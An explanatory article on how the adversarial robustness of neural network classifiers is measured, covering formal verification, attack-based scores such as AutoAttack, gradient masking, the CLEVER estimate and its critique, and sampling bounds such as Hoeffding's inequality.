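# Robustness estimates with and without a proven error bound

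## What does a robustness estimate try to measure?

A robustness estimate is a number that describes how much someone can change an AI model's input before its output becomes wrong. Engineers want such numbers for models whose mistakes can do serious harm, for instance in vehicle control, avionics or medical diagnosis. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and return one of a fixed set of classes, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute the class through many layers of simple arithmetic, using weights fitted to examples during training.

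A network can score well on ordinary test images and still be fragile. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an adversary can usually take an image the network classifies correctly and cause it to be misclassified with a change too small for the human eye to notice. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model's output becomes wrong. Without a limit, anyone could change the output by replacing the whole image with a different one. Every robustness estimate therefore depends on a disturbance set, which is the set of changes that count, and estimates for different disturbance sets are not comparable.

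### Measuring the size of a disturbance

Researchers usually describe the disturbance set with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a maximum size r. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel.

Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, with brightness 110, 100, 105 and 97 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Darkening every pixel by 3 is a change of size 3 in the ℓ∞ norm and √(4 × 9) = 6 in the ℓ2 norm. Darkening only the first pixel by 6 is a change of size 6 in both norms, so it is equal to the first change in ℓ2 but twice as large in ℓ∞. This discrepancy grows with the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues measure brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, where a change of ℓ2 size 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps of the usual scale, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred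 by 25 each or a thousand by 8 each.

Neither norm matches human judgement very well. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can be a very large change under both, though a person would hardly notice it.

### Three quantities under one name

Researchers use "robustness" for at least three quantities. The minimum distortion at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the model's decision, so it describes the worst case at that input. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the model errs on an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the original image plus random noise. Robust accuracy at size r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change of size up to r.

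All three are hard to compute for a neural network, but for a linear classifier with two classes they follow from short formulas, which makes their differences easier to see. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and picks the class by the sign of the total, w·x + b. The ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. As Cohen and colleagues point out, no shorter disturbance can change the prediction. For the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, because the smallest change that reaches the boundary moves every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that brings the total closer to zero.

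Suppose all four weights are 1 and b is −400. The classifier then returns "bright" if the brightness values add up to more than 400, and "dark" otherwise. The values in the image above add up to 412, so its score is 12. Its minimum distortion is 12/2 = 6 in the ℓ2 norm and 12/4 = 3 in the ℓ∞ norm. Darkening every pixel by 3 achieves both minimums.

Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 3 on each pixel shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation 3 × 2 = 6. The classifier errs only if the score falls by 12 or more, which is two standard deviations, so the error probability p is about 2.3%. In general, p = Φ(−D/σ), where D is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 6, equal to the minimum distortion, but the classification stays correct in almost 98% of draws because the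 noise seldom points in the damaging direction.

The contrast is far greater in a large image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier on such photographs has the same distance D = 6 at some image, noise with σ = 3 still causes an error in 2.3% of draws, but the typical noise vector now has a length of about 1,160, almost two hundred times the minimum distortion.

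The table applies the four-pixel classifier to five images whose correct class is "bright". Image A is the one above.

| Image | Score | Minimum distortion, ℓ2 | Minimum distortion, ℓ∞ | Failure probability at σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2.3% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 36.9% |
| C | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | below 0.0001% |
| D | 8 | 4 | 2 | 9.1% |
| E | −6 (wrong) | 3 | 1.5 | 84.1% |

Plain accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 3 is 60%, because only images A, C and D are classified correctly and lie more than 3 from the boundary. At size 5 it drops to 40%. The failure probability averaged over the five images is 26.5%, so accuracy under noise is 73.5%. These figures all correctly describe the same classifier, but they measure different things and aren't interchangeable.

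The choice of norm can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second classifier uses only the first pixel and returns "bright" if that pixel exceeds 105. On image A, where the first pixel is 110, the second classifier's minimum distortion is 5 in either norm. It is less robust than the original classifier in the ℓ2 norm (5 against 6) and more robust in the ℓ∞ norm (5 against 3).

For a linear classifier and a known σ, p determines D. This is not true of neural networks, because their decision boundaries bend. A thin region of misclassified inputs may lie right next to an image, making the minimum distortion close to zero, even though random noise lands in that region only once in a billion draws. So a tiny failure probability does not rule out a tiny minimum distortion. But if no disturbance up to size r changes a correct decision, noise that never exceeds size r has a failure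 probability of zero.

*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, raises two objections to robust accuracy. Somebody has to fix r in advance, possibly without the knowledge to do so, and the resulting percentage doesn't show how much disturbance each input tolerates. Two networks can have the same robust accuracy even if most inputs fail just beyond r in one and only much further out in the other. In the table, C and D count equally towards the 60%, although C tolerates almost four times as much disturbance as D. Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the whole distribution of per-input values, which is more informative but requires many more computations.

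### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers who cannot compute the minimum distortion exactly can still bound it from above and below. An attack, which is a program that searches for adversarial examples, gives an upper bound. Suppose an attacker darkens every pixel of image A by 4 and the output flips to "dark". That change has an ℓ2 size of 8, so the minimum distortion is at most 8. Another attacker, who alters only one pixel, needs a change of 12 and gets an upper bound of 12. Both bounds are correct, but either would mislead an engineer who took it for a safety margin, because a change of size 6 is enough to flip the output.

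An attack that finds nothing does not even give an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues say it shows only that this specific attack failed, and they add that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust. A safety claim needs a proven lower bound, a number r such that no change smaller than r alters the decision. A proven lower bound of 5 for image A would be below the true value but still safe to rely on. A bound is sound if it is proven to lie on the safe side of the true value.

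The same logic applies to robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) places the true share between the share of inputs that a verifier proves robust and the share that survives attack. For one network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the paper gives an upper bound of 48%. A single verifier certified 22% of the images, and two verifiers in sequence certified 36%. The network was the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from better proofs. The 12% of images between 36% and 48% remain undecided, and readers would not learn this from a report that gave only one of those two figures as the network's robustness.

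### Deterministic verification and its cost

The most direct way to obtain a lower bound is deterministic verification, which proves by computation, without sampling, that no disturbance in a stated set changes the network's decision. The simplest technique starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

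The ranges from interval arithmetic tend to be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, then adds them as if they were independent, which gives −4 to 4, twice the true width. This excess width accumulates over many layers. More refined methods carry linear formulas in the original inputs through the network, which gives the exact range in this example and much tighter ranges in general.

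Methods that stop there are incomplete. They never certify a false claim, but they may return "unknown" for a true one. A complete method splits the problem into cases until it finds either a proof or a counterexample. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, the verifier checks the two cases separately. Once the sign is fixed for every unit, the network is linear and easy to analyse. With 30 undecided units there may be over a billion combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of them early, but this isn't guaranteed.

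This difficulty seems inherent to the problem. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A verifier that handled every ReLU network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly. No known algorithm for 3-SAT avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any can. One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition encodes random 3-SAT formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

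That annual competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public record of what verifiers can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, and the 2026 results list thirteen tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 benchmark set, which includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle, though, because some of the VGG-16 tasks disturb a single pixel and others disturb all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers in the set, whose architecture is closer to that of current large models, have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow.

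Results on mid-sized networks show the limit more clearly. On two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 classes, the best tool settled 80% of 200 tasks within 100 seconds each, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. The tool's developers, who also proposed this benchmark, had left out images that a simpler method could already verify, so the tool would settle a larger share of tasks on an ordinary test set. On six networks trained specifically to make proofs easier, the winning verifier still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. On one of those networks, it failed to finish 14% of the tasks. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer, with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs, occupy about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any of its own bounds.

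Attempts to go further tend to give up part of the proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a range-propagation method to the next-token predictions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, at very small disturbance sizes. The method multiplies a computed quantity by a safety factor of 2.0. Sampling and attacks found no false certificate in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is encouraging but does not prove that the factor is always large enough. Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, some of which have billions of parameters.

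For larger models, people rely on approximations, and only some of these have a proven bound on their error. SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, evaluates the network at many points of the disturbance set, refines the most extreme outputs by numerical optimisation, and reports a property as true if the range it has found contains no violation. If the search misses an extreme value, the report can be wrong, and no theorem limits how wrong or how often. Its developers call these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, another entry, is a verification tool from Vanderbilt University. It includes a method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a finite sample into a range with a stated probability of containing a new case. This result is also weaker than a deterministic proof, but a theorem limits its error under assumptions that a reader can inspect.

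## How do scores without a guarantee fail?

For networks too large to verify, engineers usually attack the model and count how often the attack fails. They can also measure how steeply the model's output changes around an input and use this to estimate how much disturbance to that input the model can tolerate. Neither score has a proven error bound, and both have turned out to be far too high in some cases.

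### How an attack produces a robust accuracy

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that grows as the model gets closer to a wrong answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss changes when that pixel changes. The attacker uses it to change the image in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe it as the most popular test of adversarial robustness. Each step has the form

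xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η ∇L(xₖ)),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. P is a projection: if the new image lies outside the disturbance set, the attack replaces it with the nearest image inside. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full step.

Image A from the four-pixel example has brightness values that add up to 412, against a threshold of 400. PGD follows the gradient and darkens every pixel by 1 at each step. With a limit of r = 4, the total falls to 408, 404 and then 400, and the output flips to "dark" at the third step. With r = 2, the projection stops every pixel at 2 below its original value, so the total stays at 404 and the attack correctly fails, because the minimum distortion is 3. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD always moves in the right direction. In a neural network the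 gradient changes from point to point, and the attack can stall or move in the wrong direction.

Attack-based robust accuracy counts every image that survives the attack as robust, even if the attack missed an adversarial example. On the images tested, it is therefore always at least as high as the true robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack and the defences it broke

Croce and Hein trace many missed adversarial examples to the step size and the loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The model computes this probability from raw class scores, called logits, using an exponential function. If the logits of a two-class model differ by 10, the wrong class gets a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes no decision, so the model is exactly as fragile as before, but the gap becomes 1,000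 and the probability drops to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, the gradient vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein found this effect in a model by Atzmon and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack much more effective. They also designed a loss that rescaling does not affect, which divides the gap between the two highest logits by the gap between the highest and the third highest. Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2r and halves them at fixed checkpoints if fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

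AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses and adds two attacks of a different design. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 defence by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. That of an MNIST defence by Taghanaki and colleagues fell from 64.25% to zero, although the model classified 98.86% of the undisturbed digits correctly.

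Individual attacks failed just as badly. On a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while the same algorithm with the new loss left none. Judged by the first attack alone, the model would have seemed one of the most robust in the world.

Attack scores can also be very accurate. AutoAttack gave a score of 93.96% for an MNIST model that Zhang and colleagues trained to be easy to verify. A verifier had proven a lower bound of 93.32%, so the attack score is at most 0.64 points too high. Without that bound, nobody could have known that this score was more reliable than the 64.25% score that later fell to zero.

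### Gradient masking

Many of the collapsed defences share a fault called gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, compared differently trained CIFAR-10 models under several attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD reduced to a single large step. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an ℓ∞ disturbance of 8/255, which is 8 steps on the usual brightness scale.

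| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM examples of size 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples of size 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 |

The model trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM than with no attack, yet it misclassified every image under PGD. Gomes plotted the loss of models with masked gradients along the gradient direction and found that it rises sharply very close to the image and then quickly drops again, so FGSM's single large step passes over the peak. Training made the model resist FGSM but left it no more robust than the undefended one. PGD also overestimated the robustness of Adversarial Interpolation, which lost almost half of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack.

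Gomes lists several warning signs of gradient masking: an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, accuracy doesn't fall as the permitted disturbance grows, or an attack with no limit on the disturbance leaves accuracy above zero. An unlimited attack should reduce accuracy to zero because it could turn every image into the same grey square, but Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD. A model that shows none of these signs may still have adversarial examples that no attack tried so far has found.

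### RobustBench and its critics

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with AutoAttack as its standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats RobustBench as the field's reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Researchers testing their own defence have little to tune, so there are fewer ways for them to end up with a weak attack.

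Designers can adjust a defence until it passes a fixed test. The maintainers of RobustBench acknowledge this risk. They invite outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and they want to list the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. In 2020, for example, an early version of the RobustBench site listed the leading CIFAR-10 entry at 65.87%, a figure from the entry's own paper, because AutoAttack had lowered the model's accuracy only to 65.88%.

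Stronger attacks have since lowered many of the scores. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used an algorithm to choose which attacks to combine and how many steps to give each. Their combination beat the best known evaluation on 29 of 45 top defences on the leaderboard. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a review by an independent researcher, cites work by Guo and colleagues whose attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Talluri also reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES, a widely used training method, under certain settings, and Kassis and colleagues broke defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classification. Earlier evaluators of those image-cleaning defences had computed the gradients through the generator incorrectly and sampled its random behaviour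 too few times.

The same attack can give very different results in different software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks under the same computing budget. It gave each attack an optimality score, which is 100% if the attack matches the best combined result of all the attacks at every disturbance size. Even an attack that scores 100% has only matched the best known results. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

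Researchers with limited computing power also run reduced versions of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits one of the four attacks, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. As expected from a weaker attack, the resulting accuracies are higher than those on the leaderboard, but only by about 0.5%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) argues that a higher rank on the leaderboard does not show that a training method is better, because the models also differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images. It also says that training on very large synthetic datasets can bias robustness estimates upwards. In a later copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model is from 2023, scored 71.07% and used 50 million extra synthetic images.

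### CLEVER: a theorem with an estimate inside

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates a lower bound on the minimum distortion without running an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derive it from a theorem about slopes.

Let g(x) be the margin at input x, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the score of some other class. The other class overtakes only if g falls to zero. A Lipschitz constant L for g is a limit on its slope, so that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y in the region considered. If someone adds a disturbance d to the original input x₀, it follows that

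g(x₀ + d) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖d‖.

The right-hand side is positive when ‖d‖ < g(x₀)/L, so this quotient is a sound lower bound for that pair of classes. The smallest such quotient over all other classes is a sound lower bound on the minimum distortion.

The smallest valid L is the largest size of g's gradient anywhere in the region. "Size" means the gradient's ℓ2 length for ℓ2 disturbances and the sum of its absolute entries for ℓ∞ disturbances. The four-pixel classifier has the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) everywhere, with a length of 2 and a sum of 4, so for image A the theorem gives the exact minimum distortions, 6 in ℓ2 and 3 in ℓ∞.

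A neural network's slope varies across inputs, and a slope limit for the whole input space usually gives a bound too small to be useful. CLEVER therefore considers only a ball of radius R around x₀ and caps the score at R. The score still depends on the steepest slope inside that ball. An exhaustive search for it is impossible for a CIFAR-10 image, because the ball has 3,072 dimensions.

CLEVER therefore samples. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, the procedure for one image and one competing class was as follows.

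1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius 5, compute the size of the gradient at each and keep only the largest value.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches, which takes 512,000 gradients and leaves 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for values y below a, and 1 from a upwards, so a is an endpoint that the maxima can approach but not exceed. The fit selects the a, b and c that make the observed maxima most probable.
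4. Use the fitted endpoint a in place of L and report g(x₀)/a, or 5 if that is smaller.

Suppose the margin is 1.2 and the batch maxima cluster just below 1.9. The fit might put the endpoint at 2.0, which gives a score of 0.6. If the samples missed a thin region of the ball where the slope is 6, the theorem supports a bound of only 0.2.

One batch took 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, on a single graphics card of the time. All 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for each image and competing class, although Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a stable score. Exact verification of such a large network was not feasible.

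### Where the proof ends

The theorem holds for the true L but does not cover a fitted value. Weng and colleagues justify the fit with the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem from extreme value theory. If the largest of n independent draws, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because the gradients are bounded and this family has a finite upper endpoint.

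This theorem describes what happens as n goes to infinity. It does not bound the error at n = 1,024 or the distance between the fitted endpoint and the true one. Forecasts of rare failures in language models, which also rely on extreme value fitting, have the same problem.

The theorem's condition can also fail. Weng and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the size of the gradient takes only finitely many values, because the network consists of finitely many linear pieces. With enough draws, the maximum is the largest of these values, and no rescaling gives it a reverse Weibull distribution. Deeper ReLU networks also consist of finitely many linear pieces, so they have the same problem.

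To support their method, Weng and colleagues tested whether the batch maxima were consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution. For almost every network, the test did not reject that distribution on 99% or more of the images. But the test uses only sampled values, so a good fit to the 500 maxima doesn't rule out a steeper region that no sample reached. The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, so missing the steepest region always pushes the estimate towards overstating robustness. Extrapolating to the distribution's endpoint is meant to correct for this, but nobody has proven that it corrects enough.

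The paper's results show that the correction is sometimes too small. Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distortions found by the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen wrong class. A sound lower bound cannot exceed the distortion of a successful attack. On Inception-v3, the score exceeded it for 25% of the 100 test images when the target was the least likely class, and for 15% when the target was the runner-up. On two other large networks, it did so for at most 4%. A better attack might have exposed more errors than the CW attack did.

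Some averages were also wrong, as 5 of the paper's 33 average ℓ2 scores for targeted attacks exceeded the average change the attack needed. On MNIST-BReLU, a digit classifier whose units have a cap on their output, the average score for the least likely target was 3.312, but the attack needed an average change of only 2.349. On a simple CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up as target, the two averages were 0.599 and 0.262. MNIST-BReLU also had the poorest fit to the reverse Weibull distribution, though the test still accepted the fit for at least 93% of the images. Its score kept shifting as the number of batches grew.

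### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that the problem is more fundamental than a few bad fits: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He constructs a fragile model that receives a high CLEVER score.

Rounding each pixel up to the next of 255 levels before it enters a fragile network barely changes the network's behavior, because ordinary images have about this precision anyway. But the output, as a function of the input, is now flat except for sudden jumps. A random point almost certainly lies on a flat part, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER estimates a slope of zero and reports the largest score it can give.

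The staircase, applied to the four-pixel classifier, rounds each brightness value up to a whole number. Suppose image B, which exceeds the threshold by 2, has whole-number brightness values. Darkening two of its pixels by 1 each flips the output, and this darkening has an ℓ2 size of √2, or about 1.41. Every sampled gradient is zero, so with a ball of radius 5 the score is 5.

Goodfellow replaces each jump in the staircase with a very steep ramp, which makes the Lipschitz constant large but finite. A true staircase has no finite constant, so a defender of CLEVER could object that the theorem does not apply to it. Suppose the ramps fill a fraction 10⁻¹² of each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. A random point lies on a ramp in at least one coordinate with probability about 3,072 × 10⁻¹². Over 512,000 samples, the expected number of such points is about 0.0016, so all the sampled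 gradients vanish with a probability of about 99.8%. The theorem still holds, but the slope on a ramp is about 10¹² times that of the original network, so the guaranteed radius would shrink to almost nothing if it were computed with the correct Lipschitz constant.

Goodfellow adds that computers round every number, so any function they compute is a series of flat steps at a fine enough scale. Units inside a network can also saturate until their gradient rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so an engineer cannot tell whether a high score reflects a robust model or a failed estimate.

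### What the reply repairs

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) answers that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their model processes its input. CLEVER uses logits, so saturation in the final conversion to probabilities does not affect it. It also samples many points across a ball, and most of them lie outside any small masked region around the original image.

For staircases, Weng and colleagues propose Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had introduced for attacks. The program applies the rounding when it computes the output but ignores it when it computes the gradient. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer image classifier with unmodified inputs, coarser brightness levels or JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for unmodified inputs, 0.102 with coarser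 levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so BPDA had removed the false impression of robustness.

This repairs Goodfellow's example for anyone who knows that the staircase is there. He had said that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if its user could find and remove the cause of the vanishing gradients. But CLEVER then estimates the slope of a different function, the network without its staircase, and the theorem does not connect the two. In the four-pixel example, BPDA restores the gradient length of 2 and gives image B a score of 2/2 = 1, safely below 1.41. An image with brightness values 100, 100, 99 and 99, which the classifier labels "dark" by a margin of 2, also gets a BPDA score of 1. Yet brightening three of its pixels by even a tiny amount makes the staircase round each of them up by a full level, and the output flips.

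The other answers help less. Using logits avoids saturation at the final step but not in earlier layers. Random sampling works against small masked regions but fails when steep regions are too thin for the samples to hit, as in the ramps Goodfellow built.

Weng and colleagues also derive a second-order score, which uses the curvature of g as well as its slope. If b is the size of the gradient at x₀ and a is the largest curvature in the ball, the guaranteed radius is (−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x₀)))/a. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the least likely class as target, the second-order score averaged 0.051, compared with 0.057 for the original score and 0.310 for the CW attack. But a is also a maximum over the whole ball, which CLEVER estimates by sampling and extreme value fitting, and points sampled on the flat parts of a staircase have zero curvature as well as zero slope.

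The reply widens the range of models on which CLEVER gives sensible numbers, but it does not resolve Goodfellow's main objection. It also does not bound the error of the fitted endpoint for any finite number of samples.

### What heuristic scores do well

Attacks are the best available tool for showing that a model is not robust. A single adversarial example proves this for that input, even if the method that found it has no theoretical guarantee. CLEVER can help in the search for such examples. Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the score and the best attack may mean that a stronger attack exists.

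Scores are also useful for quick screening. Gomes found that accuracy under the single-step FGSM tracks accuracy under AutoAttack quite well among models that do not mask their gradients, so a model far off the trend deserves a closer look. Talluri tested a score by Song and colleagues that measures how well a network separates the classes internally and runs about 30 times faster than an attack. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 models had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two ordered about nine in ten pairs of models the same way. Song and colleagues had validated the score only on convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers behind current large models. GREAT Score, a later alternative that averages over many inputs, does come with a theorem about its sampling error.

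Rankings based on these scores can also be wrong. Weng and colleagues cite the higher CLEVER scores of networks with capped units as evidence that the cap makes them more robust. On MNIST with the least likely target, the cap raised the average score from 1.257 to 3.312, but the average change to the input that the CW attack needed fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349.

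## What does a proven error bound say?

Random testing can produce an estimate with a proven error bound. An engineer runs the model on n randomly drawn inputs and computes an average, such as the share of inputs on which the model errs. The bound guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value.

The error margin ε is the largest gap between the estimate and the true value that the guarantee allows. The confidence level 1 − δ is the minimum share of repeated runs in which the estimate falls within that margin. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs give an estimate within one percentage point of the true value. CLEVER's fitted endpoint has no such guarantee.

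### What is random and what is fixed

The model does not change during the test, so its failure probability p is a fixed number that the engineer doesn't know, and only the sample is random. For image B from the four-pixel example, p is known to be 36.9% under Gaussian noise with σ = 3. An engineer who draws 1,000 noise vectors might count 381 errors and estimate 38.1%, while a colleague with 1,000 fresh draws might get 35.6%. These differences from p are sampling error. The probability 1 − δ is taken over all the samples that the engineer could have drawn.

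The guarantee covers one quantity, here the failure probability p on image B under this particular noise. The test inputs or disturbances come from what is called the reference distribution, and an engineer who changes that distribution by doubling σ needs a new test. A bound on p also doesn't limit the minimum distortion, for the reasons given earlier.

The theorems apply without knowledge of the model's inner workings. In *Guarantees in deep neural networks predictions*, a bachelor's thesis that reviews the literature, Niemi (2025) notes that such sampling bounds apply to any network but that a tight bound can require a very large sample. The required n depends on ε and δ, not on the number of parameters, so a billion-parameter model needs no more tests than the four-pixel classifier.

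In the runs where the guarantee fails, it puts no limit on the size of the error.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding proved the most widely applicable of these theorems in 1963. It concerns the average of n independent measurements that all lie between 0 and 1, such as a score for each test input, or a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct answer. If m is the average in the sample and μ the true average, then

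P(|m − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative reaches a times its mean with probability at most 1/a.

1. Apply Markov's inequality to exp(sn(m − μ)), where s is any positive number. This gives P(m − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−snε) × E[exp(sn(m − μ))], where E stands for the mean over all possible samples.
2. Because the measurements are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, one for each measurement. Hoeffding showed that no factor exceeds exp(s²/8) when the measurements lie between 0 and 1.
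3. The bound is now exp(−snε + ns²/8). It is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, which accounts for the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side of the inequality equal to δ and solving for the error margin gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For 1,000 tests at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is about 0.043. The engineer who estimated 38.1% for image B can report a range from 33.8% to 42.4%, which contains the true value of 36.9%.

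Narrowing the error margin takes far more tests than raising the confidence. A margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 tests. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles the number to 38,005, whereas halving the margin at 95% confidence quadruples it.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including the most variable one, in which half the measurements are 0 and half are 1. If failures are rare, the measurements vary much less, but its margin does not shrink. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the inequality only shows that p is below about 0.039 at 95% confidence.

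### Counting failures

A direct calculation does much better. If the model fails with probability p on each independent test, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most exp(−pn), which drops below δ once p exceeds ln(1/δ)/n. So an engineer who sees no failures can report

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

at confidence 1 − δ. For 1,000 tests without failure, the bound is about 0.003 at 95% confidence, because ln(20) is about 3, and about 0.007 at 99.9%. The report is false only if p is larger than the bound and the model still passes every test, which happens in fewer than a fraction δ of runs.

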